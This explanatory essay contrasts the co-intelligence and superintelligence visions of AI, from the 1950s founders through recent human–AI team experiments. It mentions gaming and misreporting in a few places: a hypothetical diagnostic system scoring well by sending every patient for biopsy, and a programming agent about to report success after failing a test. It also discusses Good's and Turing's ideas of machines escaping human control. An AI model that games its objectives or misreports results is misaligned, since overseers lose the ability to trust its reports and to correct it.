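# Co-intelligence and superintelligence: two visions of what AI is for

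## What the two visions claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about what intelligent machines are for. Some, J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart among the earliest, wanted computers that extend human thought while keeping a person central to the work. Others wanted machines that think for themselves, and a few, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, expected those machines to surpass human intelligence. "Co-intelligence" is a recent name for the first ambition, and "superintelligence" is the usual name for what the second would produce. Neither side has a founding text or a membership, and some researchers want both kinds of machine.

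### The terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. An example would be a single system that outperformed leading physicists at physics, novelists at fiction and diplomats at negotiation. Bostrom left open what it runs on and whether it has experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

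Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which far surpass people in one area and are no use outside it. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give as examples Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a program with superhuman skill at Go, chess and shogi. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, instead call AlphaZero "superhuman narrow AI" and place Deep Blue one level lower, with systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults. They keep "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. The DeepMind usage is clearer because the hopes and fears that people attach to superintelligence depend on breadth, and chess programs have been unbeatable for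 years without bringing any of them about.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A system that could write, calculate, plan and learn new procedures about as well as a competent office worker would qualify. Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions and found that they differ over which tasks count and which people set the standard. OpenAI's, for instance, is based on economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI instead. An "emerging" AGI does at least as well as an unskilled person, which is where they placed ChatGPT in September 2023, and a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Other authors set the bar so high that AGI is hard to distinguish from superintelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of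 AI research* (2025) cites a definition from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar that requires AGI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when a definition compares AI with people, whoever claims to have built AGI can widen or narrow the set of tasks afterwards. Readers therefore need to know which tasks were included to judge an announcement of AGI.

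Co-intelligence, a term from the management scholar Ethan Mollick's 2024 book, means people and AI systems thinking and working together, with the people still contributing to the result. For example, a novelist might argue over a plot with a chatbot, throw out most of its suggestions and rewrite the rest. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) describe much the same idea in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, where they call for "partners in thought" rather than mere tools for thought.

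Much of the dispute can be described with two plainer words, augmentation and automation. Augmentation is using a machine to help a person do more or better work while still taking part in it, as when a translator uses software that proposes technical terms. Automation is using a machine to do a task in a person's place, as when an employment office lets software sort its incoming mail. The same use can count as either, depending on how broadly the task is defined. Erler and Müller observe that a calculator does arithmetic for its users rather than making them better at it. It therefore automates multiplication, but it augments an accountant, whose job includes much more than multiplying.

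Tool AI answers or computes on request and does not pursue goals by its own actions. For example, a biologist types in a protein's sequence and gets back a predicted shape. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. An agent asked about the economic effects of generative AI might search the web, download data, run code on it and write a report. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) emphasize goal-directed action under limited outside control and grade agents separately for autonomy, efficacy, complexity of goals and generality.

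### Two words, two scales

The "super" in superintelligence describes how capable a system is, while the "co" in co-intelligence describes its relationship to the people around it. The two are therefore not points on a single scale from AI as helper to AI as master. A recorded telephone menu has almost no intelligence but does work that receptionists used to do. A protein-prediction program can outperform every human at its task and still leave the biologist to choose the question and judge what the answer is good for.

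Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, work the point through with one example. They hold the model, its software tools and the user's request fixed, and vary only the part that the user plays:

- As operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code.
- As collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, and the two divide up the tasks and can take over from each other.
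- As consultant, the user gives feedback on work that the agent leads, and may have no means of editing it directly.
- As approver or observer, the user is less involved still.

The agent is equally capable throughout. On this account, developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and its capability does not determine their choice. They can require a strong agent to ask before every step and let one that can only do arithmetic run unattended all day. Morris and colleagues hold a similar view. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, their scale of relations runs from AI as tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. On that scale, greater capability makes the later relations possible but not necessary.

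The two scales are harder to separate in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, sorts them on a five-step scale of human involvement, from tasks the AI handles alone to tasks that need a person continuously. Several steps depend on what the AI needs to succeed, so a better model could move a conversation along the scale even if the user behaved as before.

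A deeper difficulty is that "co" covers both control and contribution. A patient who consents to an operation controls whether it happens but adds nothing to the surgeon's skill. People could in principle control a superintelligence in the same way, but it is less obvious what they could contribute, since by Bostrom's definition the system would be better than the best of them in practically every field. They would still know what they want, and they might have the authority to decide. Supporters of the two visions disagree about whether that is enough to call the arrangement a partnership and whether it would last, and the definitions alone cannot settle either question.

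Because "co-intelligence" and "superintelligence" address different questions, writers can combine them, and several have. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want people and AI to do AI research together on the way to a shared "co-superintelligence". Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* uses "superintelligence" for systems that tend to be domain-specific and have limited autonomy. In VentureBeat's *The promise of collective superintelligence*, an AI researcher uses it for large groups of people connected by software to solve problems together, with the stated aim of amplifying human intellect. The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research goes furthest, arguing in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as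 a collective achievement, and that separating AI from people makes systems dangerous and unproductive. Weyl's historical claim changes the meaning of the word, since Bostrom's 1998 definition deliberately excluded collectives. The claim about separating AI from people is about engineering, and it could be true however superintelligence is defined.

Writers join the two words much more often than they contrast them, and no established author seems to have set them against each other by name. The contrast is best treated as a convenient label for the older debate over whether to extend human thought or build an independent kind. Each camp in that debate is also divided. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the research on collaboration, separates Engelbart's legacy, in which the machine is a tool and the person is clearly in charge, from Licklider's, in which person and machine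 adapt to each other as partners. It warns that a team that thinks it is building a partner may give the AI more autonomy than a team that thinks it is building a tool.

### Forecast, value and strategy

People on both sides tend to conflate three claims: a forecast of what AI will become, a value judgement about what it should be for, and a research strategy for what to build next. Each needs a different kind of support. Events will confirm or refute the forecast, the value judgement needs moral and political argument, and the strategy has to do better than the alternatives for the same money.

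Actual positions also combine these claims in different ways. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* takes the prospect of uncontrollable superintelligence seriously and concludes that nobody should build it and that AI must remain a human tool. A sceptic could favour the same tools because they consider superintelligence a fantasy, sharing the strategy but rejecting the forecast. Someone else may hope for superintelligence because it could cure diseases, and think the surest way to reach it is to improve human–AI research teams first. Morris and colleagues note that the term AGI similarly serves at once as a goal, a prediction and a marker of risk.

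The computer company IBM made all three claims in a single paragraph of *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, which dates from early 2017. SwissCognitive's *Cognitive Computing* (2017) carried the same text on 10 February of that year. IBM began with a value judgement, that the purpose of its AI is to augment human intelligence. It then gave a strategy, to design products, services and policies that extend human capability. It also forecast, based on "science" as well as principle, that such systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". In *Learning to trust AI systems*, IBM preferred to call its work "augmented intelligence" because it saw little commercial or social need to create artificial intelligence.

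The forecast has held up worst. Consciousness remains an open question, but companies were selling early versions of independent agency by 2025, if that means pursuing a goal through many steps with little outside control. Feng and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator, which uses a computer on its owner's behalf, and the programming agent Devin. These products don't refute the value judgement, because one can believe that AI ought to serve human thought while knowing that it could be built to do otherwise. IBM's later statements of the principle omit the forecast.

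IBM still states the principle, but in looser words. IBM (2024) dates its formal Principles for Trust and Transparency to 2018, and in May 2026 the company still stated on one of its web pages that the purpose of AI is to "augment, not replace, human intelligence". By October 2026 its page on responsible technology had a broader version, "The purpose of Technology is to augment human capabilities", which leaves out both AI and the promise not to replace. The next line is about freeing people for "more value-adding" tasks, a phrase IBM was already using in 2023. This may be a sincere statement of the co-intelligence vision, but it rules out very little. A firm could satisfy the phrase about "more value-adding" tasks by automating a clerk's job and giving the clerk a better one.

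### One hospital, two designs

Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. On the co-intelligence design, the radiologist decides. The program marks suspicious areas and offers a second opinion, as IBM's white paper *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023) describes. Success means that the radiologist and the program together find more cancers, with fewer false alarms, than either would alone. To measure this, the hospital has to test the radiologist, the program and the pair on comparable scans. It should also check from time to time whether its radiologists are getting better or worse at reading scans without help. The white paper's measures include error rates, quality of decisions and time taken to learn new tasks. They also include labour costs, so a hospital could score very well on that measure by dismissing its radiologists.

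This design fails mostly because of human error. IBM describes a European investment bank whose alert system for money laundering produced almost nothing but false alarms. AI models removed 30 per cent of the irrelevant alerts without raising the bank's risk, and sorted the rest by type of risk for the analysts. The analysts reviewed these assessments carefully at first, but after a few months they were following them blindly, though real risks remained among the alerts. A tired radiologist could slip into the same habit and sign off on decisions that the program had in effect made. People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a program that is right.

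Builders of the superintelligence design instead want a program that beats the best radiologists, so that the hospital can act on its output without waiting for a radiologist. They judge success by the patient's outcome, and the natural test compares the program alone with doctors alone. For a full superintelligence, reading scans would be a minor task compared with choosing treatments and inventing drugs. One danger is that an error may go unnoticed because nobody left at the hospital can read a scan well enough to catch it. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, is also a problem. If the hospital rewards the system only for missing few cancers, the system can score well by sending every patient for a biopsy.

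Many hospitals would presumably end up somewhere in between. IBM reports that a European bank, one of its clients, split its fraud alerts three ways. The models handled some alerts alone, because clerks had hardly any chance of spotting the one in a thousand that mattered. Clerks called customers about others, and the most likely frauds could go to both the clerks and a specialist team. The white paper concedes that leaving some decisions entirely to AI may, "paradoxically", augment human performance. A hospital could likewise leave plainly normal scans to AI, and the answer to "who decides?" would then vary by patient.

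The co-intelligence view is harder to defend if radiologists make diagnoses worse when they overrule the program. Whether and how soon that will happen is a forecast, which a trial can test for a task this narrow. Whether patients are owed a doctor who can explain the decision and answer for it, even if the diagnosis is somewhat less accurate, is a question of value that a trial can't settle. Meanwhile, the developer has to choose a strategy, and may have enough money only for a program that explains its markings to radiologists or for one that works without them.

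## The founding proposals, 1955 to 1965

Researchers already disagreed about that choice of strategy when computers could barely play chess. Four documents from 1955 to 1965 contain most of the arguments that the two sides still use. Their authors agreed with one another more than later histories suggest.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 four American researchers proposed to spend the following summer on what they called artificial intelligence. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had created the mathematical theory of information. According to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy had asked the Rockefeller Foundation for money earlier that year, and a director there was unsure whether it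 would fund such a visionary project. The name "artificial intelligence" stuck, though it drew the complaint in 2026 that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned a two-month study by ten people. They based it on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They predicted only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, provided the organisers chose the group carefully.

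The Dartmouth proposal also described the computers of 1955 as nearly good enough. They might lack the speed and memory to simulate the brain's higher functions, but the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Later experience counts against this view. Networks of simulated neurons, one of the proposal's seven topics, became the basis of modern AI only once researchers had vastly more computing power.

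The other topics were programming, language, the difficulty of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought. None of them concerns a person who would use the machine. McCarthy and colleagues also did not propose to build anything that surpasses people. In three sentences on self-improvement, they said that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it and that some existing schemes deserved further study. The proposal is the founding document of AI as a project to reproduce human abilities, and superintelligence became part of the project later.

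### Licklider's working day

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had studied hearing and speech, could find no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as devoted to work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for information, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. When he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, he spent several hours converting the figures because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

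This is thin evidence. Licklider was the only subject, he admitted that the sample was inadequate, and he gave up on detailed records because keeping them was becoming his main activity. Taken at face value, though, the figure implies that if a computer had done all the preparation instantly, he could have done six to seven times as much thinking in the same hours. He also noticed that he had been choosing problems "to an embarrassingly great extent" by whether the clerical work was feasible, so a faster assistant would change which questions he asked as well as how soon he answered them.

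Licklider used this record to divide the work between people and computers. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask the questions, judge the results and handle rare situations for which the program had no routine. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot the graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. They might also attempt diagnosis and pattern recognition, but with "a clearly secondary status".

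Licklider called his proposed partnership between people and computers symbiosis, after the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He distinguished it from older machinery that only extended a person's arm or eye, and from systems that engineers had meant to automate completely. The operators who remain in such systems do whatever the engineers failed to automate, and are there "more to help than to be helped". Many present-day systems with a "human in the loop" fit that description better than they fit Licklider's idea of a partnership.

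Symbiosis also required computers that answered at once. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and a week later receives twenty feet of paper covered in numbers, after the battle is over. A computer that could respond immediately would be too expensive for one person, so many users would have to share it, a technique called time-sharing. He foresaw "thinking centers" within ten or fifteen years that would combine this service with the functions of a library, linked to one another and to individual users by communication lines.

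Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and pointed to an IBM program that proved geometry theorems at about the same pace as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. To avoid an argument with other enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. From that estimate, Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

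Licklider's case for symbiosis is therefore mainly strategic. It holds as long as the period before machines can do without people is long enough to justify five years of development, and it doesn't depend on machines remaining inferior. He qualifies even the rule that people set the goals with "at least in the early years". He doesn't argue that people should keep their role once machines can do without them, so anyone who now cites him in support of permanent human control has to supply the argument for it.

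### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, had a broader motive. He later recalled committing himself in 1951 to improving humanity's ability to deal with complex and urgent problems, and picturing people working together at screens connected to a computer. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he argued that a person's intellectual effectiveness depends on a system and is seldom limited by intelligence. He called this system H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artefacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Artefacts are physical tools, from pencils to computers. Language includes the concepts people use to divide up the world, and methodology covers their procedures and strategies for solving problems.

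His opening illustration is an "augmented architect" designing a building at a screen three feet across. The architect enters the dimensions of floors and walls, and the computer, called the "clerk", redraws the hillside, shows the structure from the road, and works out that one window will reflect the sun into drivers' eyes between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design decision and benefits from seeing the consequences of each one immediately, while it is still easy to change.

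Engelbart used the example of an imaginary typewriter with an attached pen-like reader to show how one improved tool can have effects far beyond its own task. A writer sweeps the reader over a line of an old draft, and the machine types it again. Making this low-level skill of copying faster changes how the writer plans and composes. The writer can assemble new drafts from pieces of old ones, write looser first drafts because they are easy to reorder, and keep track of more complicated trains of thought.

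Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick to show the same thing in reverse. Their writing became slower, larger and less precise, and he speculated that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records and developed different ideas. The effect on ideas is plausible, but the experiment only shows an effect on handwriting.

The most original part of the report is its research plan. Engelbart recommended that a group of four to six people develop tools for their own work as computer programmers. Programming suited the purpose because a program either runs or doesn't, which makes progress easy to see, and because the researchers had to write programs anyway. They would build simple tools for writing and editing text, then use them to write better programs, which would help them build the next set of tools. Elaborate measurement could wait, but if no gains were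 obvious after about a year, it would be time to bring "more science" into the approach. Later, one team, which Engelbart described as "lifting itself by the bootstraps", would keep improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into systems for the outside world.

This has the same structure as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, except that people are inside the loop. Each round produces the means for the next, as in Weston and Foerster's 2025 plan for people and AI to improve each other. But in Engelbart's version somebody has to learn the new tools before the next round can start, and he held that the mind "neither learns nor acts by large leaps". The loop can therefore run no faster than people can change how they work. That is a drawback if speed is the aim, but it also gives people repeated chances to notice that a tool is making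 their work worse. Engelbart still saw no reason why intellectual effectiveness should not gain as much as personal travel had gained since the days of horses and sailing boats. Later writers on self-improving AI noticed the likeness, and Robin Hanson's published debate with Yudkowsky on the subject includes a chapter by Hanson titled "Engelbart as UberTool?".

### Good's intelligence explosion

In October 1962, the month of Engelbart's report, I. J. Good was giving talks about a loop with nobody in it. The published version, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, contains an argument only a few sentences long:

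1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

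The claim that the machine could design even better machines needs further support, because a designer may surpass every human designer and still be unable to improve on itself. The natural reply is that the first such machine would be roughly the best that people could build, so a designer far better than people could presumably build a better one. That is reasonable, as long as physics or engineering doesn't set a limit close to the first machine's level of ability.

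For better machines to lead to an explosion, the gains must also stay large enough. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability grows more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, because the easy improvements come first, capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. Good offered no argument that the gains would stay large enough, and didn't estimate how long each generation would take. Much of the later dispute about self-improving AI is over the size of the gains and the time each generation takes.

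The argument also presupposes that somebody builds the first machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. Nothing in the paper supports the figure of double, and a sceptic has most reason to question the step from human level to far beyond it.

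Under Good's docility condition, the machine must explain how people can control it. To rely on that explanation, people must already have grounds to believe that the machine is telling the truth and aims to help them, so the condition assumes much of the control it is supposed to provide. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had earlier written that whether the outcome was a utopia or human extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". That version makes the designers responsible for the machines' aims before the intelligence explosion starts, which is closer to what researchers now call alignment.

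The mathematician Alan Turing saw the danger before Good did. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him as predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Good added a mechanism and was unusually willing to consider both good and bad outcomes. He opened the 1965 paper by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later, he noted that an economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million to the world. He suggested a million times as much for the machine, "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

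Good also wrote that, until the machine existed, people and computers working very closely together would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats. He expected their successes by about 1980 to attract large grants for further development. Good and Licklider therefore agreed on the order of events, but Licklider focused on the interim and Good on what came after it.

Good made a remark about chess that complicates Licklider's division of labour. He said that the machine has the advantage in routine calculation and the person in imagination, but that ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. If so, the division between what people and machines contribute moves in only one direction, with machines taking on more whenever somebody works out how to turn an insight into a procedure.

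Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. His guesses about how people would build one look much better. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned partly from positive and negative reinforcement and handled ordinary language fluently.

### The two laboratories

In about 1963 McCarthy founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Engelbart started a laboratory at SRI that became the Augmentation Research Center. Each was about a mile from Stanford University, according to *Turning the lens on robotics reporting*, Robohub's interview with the journalist John Markoff. Markoff's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), the main history of the contrast between the two visions, opens with the tension between the two men. In The New York Times' *Fight to win future* (2011), he had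 written that one group "worked to replace the human mind" and the other worked to augment it. In a radio interview that Zeringue (2015) reproduced, he said the question of whether machines will help people work or leave them unemployed goes back to these two laboratories.

Both laboratories depended on military money. The New York Times calls them "Pentagon-financed", and the Air Force had already shared the cost of Engelbart's 1962 report with SRI. The most important patron was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, where Licklider took charge of computing research in 1962 and funded both McCarthy and Engelbart. NASA also helped fund Engelbart's work. Licklider's choices were consistent with his paper, which treated symbiosis as the work of the coming years and thinking machines as a more distant prospect.

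McCarthy's researchers worked on robot arms guided by cameras, on speech recognition and on programs that reasoned in formal logic. McCarthy thought a working artificial intelligence would take about a decade. It did not arrive, but the laboratory trained many of the people who kept trying. Engelbart's group produced the computer mouse and a system for editing and linking documents on a screen, and showed them to the public in 1968 in a ninety-minute demonstration that admirers call "the Mother of All Demos". The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* calls this fame partly a misunderstanding, because the technology was not the main focus of his research. Engelbart described the mouse as one tool in a system that also needed new language, methods and training, and those parts spread much less widely.

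### How separate were the camps?

The early documents do not support Markoff's picture of two separate camps, though it has become standard. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), for example, says that until recently the camps "evolved in parallel but separately".

Engelbart cited a lot of AI research, including the manual for LISP, the programming language McCarthy had designed for AI work. He also listed artificial intelligence among the disciplines from which augmentation researchers should borrow. During the study, people joked that he was after an "intelligence amplifier", a term he first rejected and then accepted. He credited the term to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose essay on the subject had appeared in 1956 in a volume edited by Shannon and McCarthy, two of the four Dartmouth proposers. Engelbart named Licklider as a forerunner, and also Good, for a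 1958 article on how computers might give people ready access to scientific knowledge.

Some researchers also contributed to both visions. Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver with two colleagues, and Licklider mentioned the program as a sign of AI's promise. By 1962, according to Engelbart, Shaw was helping to build a system at the RAND Corporation that let several people use one computer from separate typewriters. McCarthy was an early advocate of time-sharing, the technique on which Licklider's symbiosis depended, and in 1963 he and Licklider published a paper on a time-sharing system for a small computer. Artificial intelligence was also "a very hot topic" at Engelbart's own institute, according to the annotated history *Douglas Carl Engelbart*.

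The distinction that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* draws between Licklider's partner and Engelbart's tool also calls for caution. Licklider wanted to work with a computer as one works with a colleague, but he gave it secondary status in everything that involved judgement. Engelbart's tools could evidently take the lead when that was useful. In his fictional demonstration, a user named Joe starts a procedure for defining a new concept and then answers the computer's questions, with the computer "in the executive seat". The computer also checks Joe's arguments for inconsistency in the same scene.

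Markoff was right that the two laboratories had different aims. McCarthy would have counted a machine that could do what people do as a success. Engelbart wanted people to be able to do what they previously could not, so a machine that designed buildings without the architect would not have served his purpose. But "two aims" describes the 1960s better than "two camps", because the same researcher could pursue both aims and the same official could fund both, as long as neither had advanced far enough to interfere with the other.

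### What each line left behind

Licklider, Engelbart and the people they funded or inspired developed interactive computing, including time-sharing, the mouse, linked documents and on-screen text editing. These are now so ordinary that few people think of them as products of a theory about human intelligence. The same work helped create the field of human–computer interaction, whose researchers study how well a person performs with a machine. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* recounts how one of its leading figures, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, continues Engelbart's side of the argument. Shneiderman rejects the idea that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, automates focusing and exposure but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. He wants designers to build such "supertools" rather than artificial teammates.

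The Dartmouth proposal gave the new discipline a name and a list of problems, several of which occupied the field for the rest of the century. In a recollection titled *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy noted that people often cite the summer project as the beginning of AI. He explained how far he agreed, pointing out that ideas about thinking machines were much older. Good's argument took longer to gain influence, but it became the starting point for philosophical work on superintelligence. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic case before examining it.

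The two fields also inherited different tests. AI researchers usually set a program a task and compare its score with a person's. Engelbart proposed comparing people using their tools with the same people working without them. He did not suggest testing the computer by itself, and in 1962 a computer could not have designed even a simple building on its own.

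## Human–AI teams put to the test

Researchers have now repeated Engelbart's comparison of people with and without their tools many times, using AI as the tool, and some have also tested the AI alone. People usually do a task better with AI than without it, but the pair outperforms the AI alone much less often. When it doesn't, an employer who cares only about the result has no reason to keep the person.

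### The consultants

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, wrote *Co-Intelligence* for people who use a chatbot alongside their own work. One reader's online notes, titled *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick, list the book's four rules. People should "always invite AI to the table" by trying it on whatever they do. They should remain "the human in the loop" and correct its mistakes. They should treat it like a person and tell it what kind of person to be, such as a sceptical editor. And they should assume that every AI they use in future will be better than the present one. The fourth rule complicates the second, because a better AI makes fewer mistakes for people to correct.

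On a podcast from Stanford Seed (2024), Mollick urged business leaders and teachers to try AI for themselves instead of waiting for it to come to them. An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which he had designed with Kate Kellogg of MIT and others, gave him a reason. It suggested that people cannot tell from the look of a task whether AI will help with it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which describes the experiment, first appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and then in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

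The experiment involved 758 consultants, about 7 per cent of the firm's consultants below management level. Each did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then assigned them at random to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the most capable model available in June 2023), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half the consultants had to think up and develop a new product, in 18 tasks that ranged from creative to analytical. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster. Consultants working alone had an average quality score of 4.38, compared with 5.68 for those who had GPT-4 without the introduction and 5.86 for those who had both.

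The other half had to use figures and interviews to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Without AI, 84 per cent of the consultants got it right, compared with 71 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. With about 120 people in each group, the gap between 71 and 60 could be chance, but the drop from 84 is too large for that. The paper's abstract gives the loss as 19 per cent, while MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* correctly gives it as 19 percentage points.

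The group with the most wrong answers finished fastest, taking about 26 minutes, compared with 38 for the consultants without AI. Its reports were also rated the most coherent, so a manager who judged reports by coherence would have trusted the group that was most often wrong.

Mollick and his co-authors called the boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of it. The experiment tested only one problem beyond the frontier, so it cannot show how often consultants meet such problems at work. It does show that highly trained people will follow a plausible wrong answer in their own field. The experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so the results cannot show how much the consultants added to the product ideas.

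### From partner to audience

By September 2025 Mollick thought that AI was moving away from the partnership his book had described. In *On Working with Wizards*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he reports giving OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the paper that had launched his academic career. The paper had taken him more than a year to write and had passed peer review. He asked the model to criticise the methods, find better ones and apply them. Nine minutes and forty seconds later he had a detailed critique. It identified a small error in how the numbers in two tables fitted together, which no earlier reader had noticed. Mollick confirmed the error, but he could not tell how the model had found it or whether it had run all the analyses it listed.

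Mollick called this working with a wizard. The user makes a vague request, receives something impressive, and has no part in what happens in between. He still thought that working back and forth with an AI was often better than leaving it to work alone. But for a growing number of tasks, people could not check everything, so he advised them to learn when to trust the result and to ask whether it was useful enough for their purpose. He worried that people most need these systems for the work they are least able to check.

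In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that much of this opacity is a design choice. The reader used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which displays its steps as it works, and often interrupted it, for example when it failed a test and was about to report success anyway. The objection is sound for a programmer watching one agent, but weaker when the work runs for hours.

*What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) describes such a case. Mollick asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to build a map showing how far a traveller can get from various cities in a given time. The model launched other agents to do the research, collected data on more than 2,200 flights, railway timetables and road speeds, then wrote and tested the code. Mollick noticed that travel times to remote places such as Greenland were only estimates and told it to find real ones. His only other contributions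 were a few small suggestions. The model had settled hundreds of details without him, and he thought the record of its work was too long to be worth following. He compared himself to a studio's client who approves the finished work without ever visiting.

In the same month, Mollick wrote in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* that AI companies had never meant to stop at helpful chatbots. His second book, *Co-Existence* (2026), is about working with AI that is "sometimes, but not always, better than you". Arnold (2026) explains in *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice* that the book divides the ways of working into three. A centaur splits a job into separate parts for the person and the AI. A cyborg passes the work back and forth with the AI until the parts blur. A conjurer delegates a substantial task and then mainly checks the result.

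### Better than whom?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of MIT collected the evidence on whether such contributions help. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, with 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Their meta-analysis, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 measurements from these experiments.

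"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" judges teams by two standards. A team shows "human augmentation" if it does better than the person alone. It shows "human–AI synergy" only if it also does better than the AI alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly, a program 90 per cent, and the doctor using the program 85 per cent. This team shows augmentation but not synergy, because the program alone would have diagnosed more patients correctly.

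Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from different kinds of task using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, which puts the average team ahead of about 74 per cent of people working without AI if scores follow a bell curve. The teams scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI. This second comparison is slightly unfair to the teams, because the better performer's lead in a small experiment may be partly luck, but it is the right comparison for an employer who can choose between the person and the AI.

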